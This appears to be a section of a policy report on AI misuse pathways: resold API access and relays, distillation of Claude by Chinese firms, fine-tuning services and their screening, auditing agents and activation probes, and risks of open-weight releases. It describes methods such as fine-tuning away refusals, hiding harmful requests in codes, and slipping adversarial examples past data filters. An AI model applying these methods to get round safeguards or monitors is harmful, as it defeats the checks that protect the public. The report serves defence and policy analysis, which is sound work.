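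The researchers investigated which models customers were really getting by fingerprinting, which compares a model's replies with the characteristic replies of known models. They checked 24 endpoints, the addresses through which software reaches particular models. Eleven (45.83%) failed, and another three (12.5%) differed substantially from the official model. Fingerprint matches are probabilistic, so they support a claim of substitution but don't prove it. The model tests covered only three services, chosen partly for their popularity, so the results can't give a substitution rate for the whole market, although Qian describes the audit as finding widespread swapping across 17 services.

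Substitution matters more for some harms than others. A weaker model might write the fraud group's letters well, but it could be useless for a cyberattack that only the best models can help with. The safety results were also unpredictable, with scores for harmful output ranging from about 0.23 points below the official model's to nearly twice as high. Researchers who test safeguards through a relay may therefore report a weakness that the official model doesn't have, or miss one that it does.

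The number of relay servers is also easy to misread. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a study by Team Cymru, an internet security company, confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later counted more than 80,000. The increase could reflect more searching as well as more relays. Some servers may also have only one user, since Qian found that some developers had built their own relays to protect their privacy.

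Those first 10,867 relays ran on 457 networks, and no hosting company accounted for more than about 11%. Asking one or two hosts to remove them would leave most of the relays running. In one cluster of 304 relays, Team Cymru saw connections from more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong. The number of connecting addresses is better evidence of shared use than the number of servers, although one person can use several addresses and several people can share one.

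Seventeen relays sent traffic straight to Anthropic, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4. Markovic notes that so much uploading could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but that Team Cymru couldn't read the messages or confirm their purpose. Ordinary programming tools can produce a similar imbalance because they often send a lot of code and get a short answer back.

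Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) examines payments to relay services. Of the 100 services surveyed, 40% accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, which are designed to keep a steady value. Payments from wallets the company suspected of having Chinese links rose above normal in the days after new American models came out.

Chainalysis sells software for tracing cryptocurrency, so it has a commercial interest in showing that tracing is useful. It acknowledges that its data can't confirm why the payments rose. Customers might have wanted to copy the new models, or just to try them. The 40% is also a share of services, not of income, and a service that accepts cryptocurrency may still receive most of its income through WeChat or Alipay.

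### Copying a model through resold access

Resold access creates a second misuse pathway through distillation. A company, perhaps with only commercial aims, may train its own model on a strong model's answers and release the result. Someone else can then misuse the copied abilities without contacting the original developer.

A copied model can lack its teacher's safeguards because classifiers and account checks stay on the original developer's servers. The copier can also leave refusals out of the training data and may add few safeguards of its own. Because blocked answers don't reach the copier, the student model won't necessarily learn dangerous facts that the teacher withheld. But it can acquire general skill in reasoning, programming or using tools, which a later user might apply to a harmful task.

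In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude in this way (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by their volume, repetition and narrow focus across many accounts. It linked them to the companies through technical records and, in some cases, evidence from industry partners. One relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. MiniMax's campaign was still active when Anthropic discovered it. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic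 model within 24 hours of the model's release.

This evidence is detailed, but it comes from a competitor of the accused companies, and outsiders can't check the underlying records. Anthropic's warning that illicit copies are "unlikely to retain" safeguards is a prediction, and the company gave no test results for the models it said the campaigns had produced. SecureBio's finding that the best open-weight model refused less than half of its dangerous prompts fits the prediction, but doesn't show that distillation caused the low refusal rate.

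The White House made a broader accusation on 23 April, in a memo that described industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities based mainly in China, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the entities used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Anthropic was worried about losing safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks. Kratsios's warning about lost safeguards also covered protections that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

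In September, three U.S. security agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). CyberScoop quotes the agencies' claim that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. This is a much stronger claim than saying the companies collected many answers. Supporting it would require showing how much worse their models would have been without those answers.

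China's embassy called the White House's accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that American unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models, has turned a technical dispute into a political one. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over where illicit distillation ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic accepts that distillation is legitimate and says that developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to copying a competitor's model without permission through fraudulent accounts.

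Qian makes a different criticism, arguing that both Anthropic and the White House misread the relay market by treating it as something a few AI companies designed for copying, when those companies are only a small part of the trade. Her objection applies more strongly to the White House's account, because Anthropic did describe commercial services that resold access and served unrelated customers.

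Her account also suggests a way of copying models that Anthropic's detection methods could miss. If relay operators sell records of their customers' work, an AI company could buy useful training data without sending any requests itself. The original requests would be genuine and varied, so they would lack the repetition that exposed the campaigns Anthropic found. The evidence for such sales is weak. Collections of Claude's reasoning circulate on Hugging Face without a clear source, and people other than relay customers could have produced them.

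### Possible remedies

Developers can start by vetting the businesses they allow to resell access. A useful review would establish who owns the reseller, how it identifies its customers and whether it can cut off one customer without shutting down its whole service. The reseller could begin with a small allowance and get a larger one after handling some abuse reports properly. Vetting would improve the authorised routes but would not cover unauthorised relays, because they do not apply for approval.

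Developers also disagree about who should be allowed to buy access. Anthropic refuses companies more than 50% owned by businesses headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate. According to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*, Google permits use in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that ban distillation, while OpenAI accepts some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections. The Financial Times reported that both Google and OpenAI had supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. OpenAI later suspended users linked to Alibaba over suspected distillation.

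In these cases the developers could know the buyer's name, but they also needed to know who controlled the buyer and what it would do with the model's answers. Selling to such a subsidiary can be legal under current export rules, so blocking these sales depends largely on the developer's own policy. If one developer refuses a customer that another accepts, the copying may just move to a different model.

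A contract could also require an authorised reseller to give each end user a fixed code and send it with every request that user makes. The code needn't reveal the user's name. The developer could use the codes to link the fraud group's requests, then ask the reseller, which would hold the identity records, to investigate. The developer would have to audit the codes, because a dishonest reseller could give one customer many codes or give many customers the same code. This requirement would help most with lawful aggregators, whose customers may be hard for the developer to tell apart even though nobody is hiding them.

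Sharing signs of abuse is more promising for unauthorised relays. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and authorities, and Team Cymru gave affected AI companies the addresses of the relays it found. PBS (2026) reports that the U.S. government also plans to work with AI companies to identify distillation campaigns. When a relay uses several developers' models, one company's discovery could help the others close the relay's accounts before they gather the same evidence themselves.

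These lists go out of date quickly if operators can replace accounts within hours, so companies need to exchange them almost as fast. Companies also need a way to correct mistakes, since an address can pass from a relay to an innocent customer. A shared address usually identifies the relay but not the person behind a harmful request. To identify that person, investigators would need the operator's records or help from a payment company.

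The developer can see how each account pays it, and Anthropic says shared payment methods were among the signs that connected DeepSeek's accounts. Customers' payments to the relay are harder for the developer to see, but police or tracing companies might use them to find the operator or a particular buyer. Cryptocurrency tracing can't help with the 60% of services in Chainalysis's survey that didn't accept cryptocurrency. For these, investigators would depend mainly on banks and Chinese payment companies, which may not cooperate with an American inquiry.

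Wider lawful access could reduce demand for shadow APIs, whose growth Zhang and colleagues attribute to high prices, difficulty in paying and regional restrictions. Suppose a relay has 10,000 customers, 20 of whom have harmful aims. If 8,000 ordinary customers leave for a lawful service, the harmful share of the relay's customers rises from 0.2% to 1%. The relay then has fewer customers to cover its costs, and the 20 have less ordinary traffic to hide in. The developer also gets a more accurate record of the customers who moved to the lawful service.

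Legal access alone might not draw many users away from relays. A student who pays a relay 14% of the official price may keep using it even if Anthropic offers legal access, so the legal service would probably need a cheap tier, perhaps with a less capable model. Developers also can't open the Chinese market by themselves. Qian, in *How to Use Banned US Models in China*, explains that Chinese internet controls make Claude unreachable even though the government hasn't formally banned it, and AI services there need government approval. Anthropic also stays out of China for national security reasons, which cheaper access for students wouldn't resolve. Developers can do more where the only obstacle is price or a means of payment, for example by offering discounts to researchers in countries they already serve.

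## Fine-tuning services

A fine-tuning service lets customers change a model, which can weaken the refusals that the developer trained into it. A reseller, by contrast, can hide who is using a model but usually doesn't change it.

### What fine-tuning changes

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer uploads example requests, each paired with an ideal answer. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts those answers. In simplified form, for *N* examples:

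Loss = −(1/*N*) × the sum of log *P*(answer, given request)

An example answer adds nothing to the fine-tuning loss if the model already gives it a probability of 1, and adds a lot if the model gives it a low probability. Training on this loss reinforces refusals of dangerous requests only if the customer's examples include refusals. It can therefore improve the model at the customer's task while weakening its refusals. The dangerous information can remain in the model, because refusal training makes a model withhold it without erasing it.

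An attacker who fine-tunes a model needs it to answer harmful requests and remain fluent, so a defence can work either by preserving the model's refusals or by making the model useless when someone removes them. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of defences against malicious fine-tuning, measures how well a tuned model predicts harmful answers and, separately, how well it still does on ordinary tasks.

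Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for attackers. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) puts the price of one fine-tuning attack through OpenAI's service at less than $0.20. In a larger set of experiments, reported in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025), each job cost $120 on average.

Honest customers can also weaken refusals by accident, though it's hard to say how much. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) cites an experiment in which a model complied with 80.8% of harmful requests after training on 10 benign examples. But Egler and colleagues describe what seems to be the same experiment as a deliberate attack, so the figure is weak evidence about accidental effects. In their own tests, a model they trained on harmless text in Kashmiri occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its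 answers weren't very helpful or coherent.

Fine-tuning can also add skills. Suppose the fraud group trains a model on thousands of genuine letters from a bank. The model could get much better at imitating the bank's letters while still refusing every openly criminal request, so testing its refusals would not reveal the new skill.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies tasks and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores the answers. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The service has to check both the data and what the grader rewards, because harmless questions can come with a harmful scoring rule. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a type of grader, still in private preview, that runs on a remote server. With such a grader, the service might see the scores but not the rule behind them.

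### How a job passes through a service

A service has six opportunities to notice or limit misuse:

| Stage | What the service compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Customer admission | The applicant's identity and history with the entry rules | A stolen account, or an established customer with a new, harmful purpose |
| Data screening | Each example with a list of prohibited content | Examples that are harmful only in combination |
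| Training | The model's answers with the customer's examples or grader | Refusals that weaken as the task improves |
| Testing the tuned model | Its answers to a set of dangerous requests with a pass mark | Harmful behaviour that ordinary test questions don't bring out, and new skills |
| Serving behind filters | Each request and reply with prohibited content | Harmful content that the filter doesn't recognise |
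| Monitoring | Use over time with the customer's usual or stated purpose | Misuse that is brief, or that looks like the stated purpose |

Before admitting a customer, the service can ask what the model is for. The answer is easy to fake, but the service can compare it with the training data and with how the model is later used. For example, a model for sorting customer complaints should not be getting questions about malware.

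Data screening usually rejects a file only if it contains too many flagged examples. Egler and colleagues ran the data from eight attacks through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged nothing in most of them. In one dataset, 1% of the examples were adversarial and the rest came from a harmless public collection. The tool flagged about 11% of that collection, including a passage about death, but none of the adversarial examples. A stricter limit would have blocked honest users of the collection without detecting the attack.

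Customers have complained that fine-tuning services wrongly reject their training data. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that OpenAI had rejected a file for its newer models, although the same file worked with GPT-3.5 and the moderation tool found nothing wrong with it. Ayala (2025), a Microsoft customer, objected in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* that the data check had rejected examples of violence that her organisation needed to train a classifier. These are the customers' own accounts, and they don't show how often screening fails. But people who build safety filters need harmful examples, so a service needs a way to approve such data.

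During training, the service can try to protect the model's refusals directly. *Antibody* (2026) reduces how much harmful examples change the model's weights. Other methods mix in safety examples, but *Safety at One Shot* reports that this requires a lot of carefully chosen data and computing power. It instead proposes repairing the model after training, using a single example. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that existing defences collapse if harmful training continues for long enough. A hosted service can limit how long training continues, but nobody can impose that limit on someone who has downloaded the weights.

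OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories, such as hate, self-harm and instructions for illegal acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. This helps honest customers correct their data, but it also gives dishonest ones some feedback. No category is specifically about cyberattacks or biological weapons, so a model that had become dangerous only in biology could pass if it did well enough on the other questions in the same category.

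The service also has to test every version that a customer can use. OpenAI saves versions from up to three points in a job, and customers can use them like any other model. Microsoft says that a customer who pauses a job on its platform can use the partly trained model only after a safety evaluation. OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune a model they have already fine-tuned. In that case, the service should compare the result with the developer's original model, because small losses could add up over several jobs.

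Filters on requests and replies can still work after a model has lost its refusals. Microsoft applies these filters by default but lets customers configure them. Ayala's organisation, for example, already had approval to change its filters. A customer with weaker filters and a model with weaker refusals has less protection from both, so one reviewer should consider the two changes together.

### Who runs the service

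A developer that runs its own fine-tuning service knows how it trained the model to refuse and has the original model's test results for comparison. It can also examine the training data, the tuned model and the tuned model's later use together.

On a cloud platform, one company may develop the model while another holds the fine-tuning data. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* says that a customer's proprietary data never leave AWS's environment during fine-tuning. The model's developer may therefore be unable to examine suspicious material, as with Claude conversations on Bedrock, so AWS would have to recognise a malicious dataset itself.

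A third party that tunes open-weight models may have no contact with their developers. AWS also tunes open-weight models, and *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (AWS, 2026) lists models that originated with OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba's Qwen team and DeepSeek. The service has to test each base model as well as the tuned versions, because the base models' safeguards may differ from the start. It also has less power over a customer it rejects.

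| | Developer's own service | Cloud platform with a closed model | Third party with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows how the original learned to refuse | The service | The developer | The developer, which may have published little |
| Who sees the training data | The service | The cloud company, and perhaps the developer | The service |
| Who can switch off the tuned model | The service | The cloud company | The service, unless it has handed over the weights |
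| What a rejected customer can do | Try another model | Try another model | Download the same model and train it elsewhere |

*Surgery* (2026), which proposes another training-stage defence, argues that hosting a tuned model makes the provider wholly responsible for its safety. This responsibility is simplest to assign when one company develops, tunes and hosts the model. On a cloud platform, the developer and the cloud company need to agree in advance who tests the tuned model.

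### Which models customers can tune in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. It stopped admitting new organisations on 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, it has also refused new jobs from organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can't create jobs after 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's November schedule. Other companies still offer fine-tuning, but mostly for older or smaller models:

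| Model | Service | Terms | Terms as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | OpenAI | Existing, recently active customers | November 2026 |
| GPT-5 | Microsoft Foundry | By invitation | June 2026 |
| o4-mini | Microsoft Foundry | Generally available | June 2026 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Microsoft Foundry | Current customers | February 2026 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Amazon Bedrock | On the list of supported models | July 2026 |
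| Nova 2 Lite, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B | Amazon Bedrock | On the list for reinforcement fine-tuning | August 2026 |
| gpt-oss-120b and 11 other open-weight models | Amazon SageMaker AI | Supported without the customer managing servers | March 2026 |

None of these lists includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Fable or Mythos. The only Claude model on AWS's Bedrock list dates from March 2024. The most capable closed model in the table is probably GPT-5, which customers can tune only if Microsoft invites them. An attacker using these services would have to accept a much less capable model to get weaker refusals.

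OpenAI doesn't appear to have closed its fine-tuning platform for safety reasons. According to Tessl, a software company, OpenAI told developers it was closing the platform because its newest models reduce the need for fine-tuning. The rule about recent use also selects customers by how active they are, which doesn't show whether they are trustworthy.

Tuned models also keep running after the service stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI will switch off each one when it retires the underlying model, which is due on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4.1, though some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after that. Until these models are gone, a review of the pathway has to cover them as well as new jobs.

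Some of the demand, including any malicious demand, will probably move elsewhere. In February, a Microsoft employee advertised Microsoft Foundry as the only place to fine-tune gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*).

### Why checking single examples isn't enough

Davies, Winsor and colleagues showed in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, published by the UK AI Security Institute, that there is a fundamental limit to checking training data or later use for individual harmful examples, because every example in an attack can be harmless on its own.

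A better filter of the same kind can't remove this limit, so defenders have to look at how the examples relate to each other. A thousand letters from the same bank are suspicious if the customer has no connection with it, even if each letter is harmless. Defenders can also compare the tuned model with the original, since a harmful job has to change the model's behaviour. Once the customer starts using the model, the customer's requests may reveal a purpose that wasn't apparent from the training data.

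### An agent that audits the whole job

Egler and colleagues built an AI agent that examines a job before the customer can use the model. It could use six tools:

- reading individual training examples
- summarising the whole dataset, so that it doesn't overlook a few unusual examples
- asking the original and tuned models the same questions
- running a standard test of 330 harmful requests
- adapting that test to patterns it found in the training data
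- writing and running computer code

The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, chose its own steps and then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. The team audited eight malicious models and five harmless ones 20 times each. It then set the alarm threshold so that 1% of the audits of harmless models would be false positives. At that threshold, the agent with access to all the tools detected 56.2% of the malicious jobs.

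| Tools | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| Standard test only | 19.4% |
| Training examples only | 23.1% |
| Examples and questions to both models | 20.3% |
| Examples, questions and adapted test | 47.7% |
| The same, with dataset summaries | 4.2% |
| The same, with summaries and code | 56.2% |

The standard test did badly on its own because many of the malicious models behaved well when asked ordinary questions. The agent did much better when it used the training data to decide what to ask. For example, it could work out a code from a few examples and then question the model in that code.

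The drop to 4.2% at a 1% false-positive rate looks strange because the agent had gained a tool. It may come from a few harmless audits with very high scores, since the last two combinations were almost equal at a 5% false-positive rate (59.5% and 60.1%). Each combination had only 100 harmless audits, so a 1% rate means a single false alarm. One false alarm in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%, and the real uncertainty is greater because the audits covered only five harmless models.

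The agent detected every kind of attack at least some of the time. It did worst when the training data contained no visible hint of the harmful aim, and it also did poorly with more elaborate codes. It usually missed small amounts of adversarial data in a large file unless it could summarise the whole file. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the agent and failed, but they expect that skilled attackers could write data that distracts or misleads it.

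Some false alarms had a real cause. The Kashmiri model did occasionally answer harmful requests, so the agent was right that training had weakened its refusals, even though the data were harmless. A service might reasonably block such a model until the customer fixes it, but it shouldn't treat the customer as an attacker. It therefore needs more than one score to distinguish a dangerous model from a malicious customer.

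An audit in which the agent could only read the training examples and question both models cost about $1, less than 1% of the average job's price. Using all the tools costs more. The team also had ten agents audit a job and an eleventh review their work. With the same two tools, this detected 49.4% of malicious jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. It would probably cost more than $10 a job, which is still small compared with a $120 training bill.

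A developer's own safeguards can hinder auditing. The team chose Sonnet 4 partly because the safeguards on the more capable Opus 4 made it refuse to handle content about weapons or explicit codes. Auditors may therefore need the kind of managed access that developers give to cybersecurity teams.

### Probes of a model's internal activations

Another way to detect misuse is to look inside the model while it processes a request. At each layer, the model turns the text into a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the request is harmful:

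*P*(harmful) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are values the probe learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The calculation takes far less compute than running the model, so a service can apply it to every request.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* tested a probe on seven attacks that hid harmful requests in codes. The probe's training data included four of the codes but not the other three, one of which came from a family absent from that data.

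| Monitor | Lowest detection rate for any attack | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0% | 0.2% |
| A separate leading model | 45.8% | 100% |
| The tuned model, checking its own requests | 87.4% | 99.9% |
| Probe | 96.8% | 100% |

The probe averaged over 99%, and its lowest score was on one of the new codes. The tuned model did fairly well at checking its own requests, but an attacker can choose training data that make these checks unreliable. Outside models don't have that weakness, but they may not be able to decode a code that the tuned model has learned. A probe uses what the tuned model has learned without relying on its answer.

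If the probe detects 96.8% of harmful requests and each request has an independent chance of getting past it, an attacker who sends 30 has a 62% chance of getting at least one through. But those 30 requests would also produce about 29 alerts. A service that suspended the account after the first few alerts would probably stop the attacker, while one that only blocked individual requests might not.

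The benchmark covers only attacks that use codes, and only on versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers didn't test the probe against attackers who knew about it and tried to avoid it, or train it for the kind of attack that Davies and colleagues studied. A probe trained only on plain text also did much worse on new codes than one whose training data included a single family of codes. A service that relies on probes therefore has to keep adding new kinds of attack to the training data, and probably has to train a new probe for each base model.

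*CANARY* (2026) is designed to work without labelled examples. It searches a tuned model's internal activations for signs of harmful training before the model produces any harmful text, and distinguishes this from judging individual requests. A service could use such a method to choose which models to audit more closely.

### When most alarms are false

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are malicious, and audits them all with the best single agent from Egler and colleagues' tests:

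| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious jobs | 5.6 | 4.4 | 10 |
| Honest jobs | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| All jobs | 105.5 | 9,894.5 | 10,000 |

Only about 5% of the flags are right (5.6 ÷ 105.5). If the service blocked every flagged job automatically, it would turn away about 18 honest customers for each attacker it stopped. If the true false-positive rate were 5%, which the test can't rule out, about 500 flags would be wrong and only 1% would be right. The number of jobs is plausible, since customers had trained hundreds of thousands of models by April 2024, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024).

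The flags are still useful for choosing which jobs people should review. A flagged job is about 50 times as likely to be malicious as a job chosen at random. If each review takes two hours, 105 reviews would occupy one person for just over five weeks. If reviewers recognise 90% of the malicious jobs they see and clear 95% of the honest ones, they would block about five malicious jobs and five honest ones, which is much fairer to customers than automatic blocking. But reviewers can't catch the 4.4 malicious jobs that the agent never flagged, and after seeing so many harmless cases they may start approving flagged jobs out of habit.

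Reviewers could also ask for information that the agent doesn't have, such as why the customer needs the data. Ayala's organisation could have explained its classifier, but the fraud group would have to invent a reason for having thousands of a bank's letters, and the service could check that reason with the bank.

Restricting the service to verified customers reduces the number of attacks that reach the agent. Suppose verification excludes half of the 10,000 jobs, including eight of the ten malicious ones. Among the remaining 5,000, the agent catches 1.1 malicious jobs and misses 0.9, down from 4.4 missed before. It also flags about 50 honest jobs, so only about 2% of the jobs it flags are malicious. The flags are less accurate even though the service is safer, because malicious jobs now make up a smaller share of the total. A company that judged its safeguards by the accuracy of their flags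 might wrongly conclude that verification had made the service less safe.

Verification in this example also excludes 4,992 honest jobs. As with other identity checks, a service could exclude fewer by verifying only the customers who want its most capable models. Microsoft's terms already differ by model, with o4-mini generally available and GPT-5 available by invitation.

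## Downloadable models and biological design tools

If a fine-tuning service turns a customer away, the customer can download an open-weight model and train it on private computers, where the service's checks and most of the safeguards on hosted models don't apply.

### What remains after a release

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of the copies permanently, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Some safeguards disappear at that point, while others stay in the weights:

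| Safeguard | On the developer's servers | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks and bans | Apply to every customer | Gone |
| Classifiers and monitoring | Can cover every request | Work only if the user chooses to run them |
| Withdrawal and repair | The developer can replace the model for everyone | Old copies stay in use |
| Refusal training | Shapes every reply | Remains until someone trains it away, which is often easy |
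| Data filtering | Limits what the model knows | Remains, but further training can restore some of the missing knowledge |
| Resistance to modification | Matters mainly for fine-tuning | May slow an attacker down |

Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training, which researchers call unlearning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns that attackers may be able to reverse it with modest effort. Other methods are meant to make the weights hard to alter. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes one that adds defensive layers to a model and another that encrypts its parameters so that only someone with a key can modify them. The paper describes both as promising but at an early stage.

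### Testing the worst case

Attackers can alter an open-weight model, so tests of the released version can't show how dangerous it could become. In a worst-case evaluation, the developer does what an attacker might do: before release, it trains its own model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field, then tests the result.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company considered before releasing gpt-oss-120b. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the High level for biology and chemistry or for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of openly available models. A model is rated High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

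In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a technically skilled attacker who could collect specialist data and spend at least $1 million on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing, and it then refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They trained other versions to do as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity, and released none of them.

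The main comparison was with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High in both fields.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Substantial gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | A slight gain, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's own tests, worse on the rest | Equal or worse |
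| Compared with other open-weight models | Usually the best, often by a small margin | Not compared |

The trained model's results were slightly less reassuring on four further biology tests from SecureBio, where it scored about the same as o3 on average. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, and the company released it.

The cybersecurity result may not last. Without hints, none of the models, including o3, completed any of the five simulated networks in the test. Most of the failures the team examined had little to do with security. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches. Better software for running the model might correct some of these faults without changing the weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple tools and fairly small training datasets, so they may have underestimated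 what an attacker could achieve. Methods for getting more out of a released model keep improving even though its weights stay the same, so the worst harm it could enable can increase after the developer has finished testing.

The comparison with other open-weight models has the opposite bias. The team gave the extra training only to gpt-oss, so it underestimated what attackers could do with rival models and probably overestimated the marginal risk of releasing its own.

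Marginal risk can also be misleading across a series of releases. Suppose each new open-weight model is 5% more capable than the best one already available. Every developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but after ten releases the best available model is 63% more capable than at the start. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues recommend also considering absolute risk.

### Practice in 2026

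Worst-case evaluation doesn't appear to have become standard. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of the model card for an open-weight model that Meta released in August 2026, lists chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks among the subjects of its safety work, but the list alone doesn't establish that anyone tested a maliciously trained version. For an earlier open-weight model, Code World Model, Meta explicitly left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that the attacker wouldn't be an expert in developing language models. OpenAI assumed that the attacker would be one, so the same model could pass under Meta's assumption but fail under OpenAI's.

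Some leading open-weight models have such weak safeguards that an attacker wouldn't need to fine-tune them to get help with potentially harmful tasks. SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive cyber tasks and on biology tasks with both legitimate and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 also helped with offensive cyber operations without refusing when the British and American governments' testing institutes evaluated it.

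AISI had planned to test Kimi K3 once its weights were public. Tests at that stage can warn defenders, but they come too late to affect the decision to release. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that this decision rests entirely with each developer, with no shared standards to guide it.

### The case for openness and for tiers

Open-weight models have benefits that a hosted service can't fully match. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone. A company can adapt the model to its work and rely on it for years, because no supplier can change or retire it. Researchers can study the weights directly, and AISI does some of its safety research this way.

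These benefits are harder to value. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software contributes about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, and another that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy. Neither estimate covers open-weight AI, and the researchers acknowledge that direct evidence is limited. Some developers also believe that public scrutiny finds more safety problems than internal testing does. But developers can't fix those problems for every user of an open-weight model, as they can with a hosted one. They can only publish a new version and hope that people switch.

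Özcan and colleagues propose that developers decide how openly to release each model according to its demonstrated safety. In their scheme:

- Most models could remain open to everyone.
- If a model exceeds a danger threshold but has clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it.
- Other researchers could work with such a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.
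- Some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

The proposal depends on thresholds that don't yet exist. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop them with specialists in fields such as biological and chemical weapons. They don't expect licences alone to prevent misuse, since the Chinese military allegedly used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited it.

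The risk of a leak from verified downloads grows with the number of users. If each researcher has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, whether deliberately or through poor security, the chance of at least one leak is about 2% with 20 researchers, 26% with 300 and 95% with 3,000. A single leak can make the model available to everyone, so this tier works best for small groups, and a sandbox is safer for larger ones.

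Developers also have to agree on the tiers, or one company's restraint will achieve little. In 2025 Anthropic applied extra safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it might help with weapons. Meanwhile, DeepSeek published an open-weight model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so DeepSeek's model may not have been equally dangerous, but its scores show how quickly an open model can approach the general capability at which another developer has become cautious.

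### How far open-weight models trail

AISI has measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed models in cybersecurity. In July 2026, it estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

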